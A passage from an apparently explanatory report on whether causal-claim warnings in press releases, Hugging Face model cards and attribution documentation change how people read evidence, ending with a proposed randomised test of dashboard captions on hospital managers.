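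Another trial, by Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019), directly tested causal wording in 312 press releases about health research from nine British press offices. The researchers randomly assigned some releases to have their causal claims matched to the strength of the evidence, and some to have a statement about causality added. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases for releases assigned to the first change, compared with 52% for the others. The difference was much larger among releases that actually carried the new wording, but that comparison was no longer random because press officers chose whether to accept it. The changes did not noticeably reduce news coverage, which weakens the objection that careful claims attract no attention.

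Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and were much less likely to complete the one on limitations, where a warning about causal readings might appear. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models tended to rise. This shows that documentation can attract users, but not that they read the limitations or avoided a prohibited use.

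The salary experiment is still the most direct evidence that a warning changes causal beliefs. But some clinical papers contradict their own warnings, and many business papers misread SHAP despite the warning in its documentation.

None of these studies tested whether a completed attribution checklist or an entry like the one above stops people from acting on a score. Researchers could test the entry by showing hospital managers one of the two captions at random and asking whether they would expand, keep or cut home nursing. If 40% would cut it after the first caption and 25% after the second, about 150 managers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group could see the first caption with the full entry one click away, as it would be on most dashboards. The managers should also rate a feature whose effect a randomised trial has established, since a warning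 that made them distrust every feature equally would not improve their decisions.
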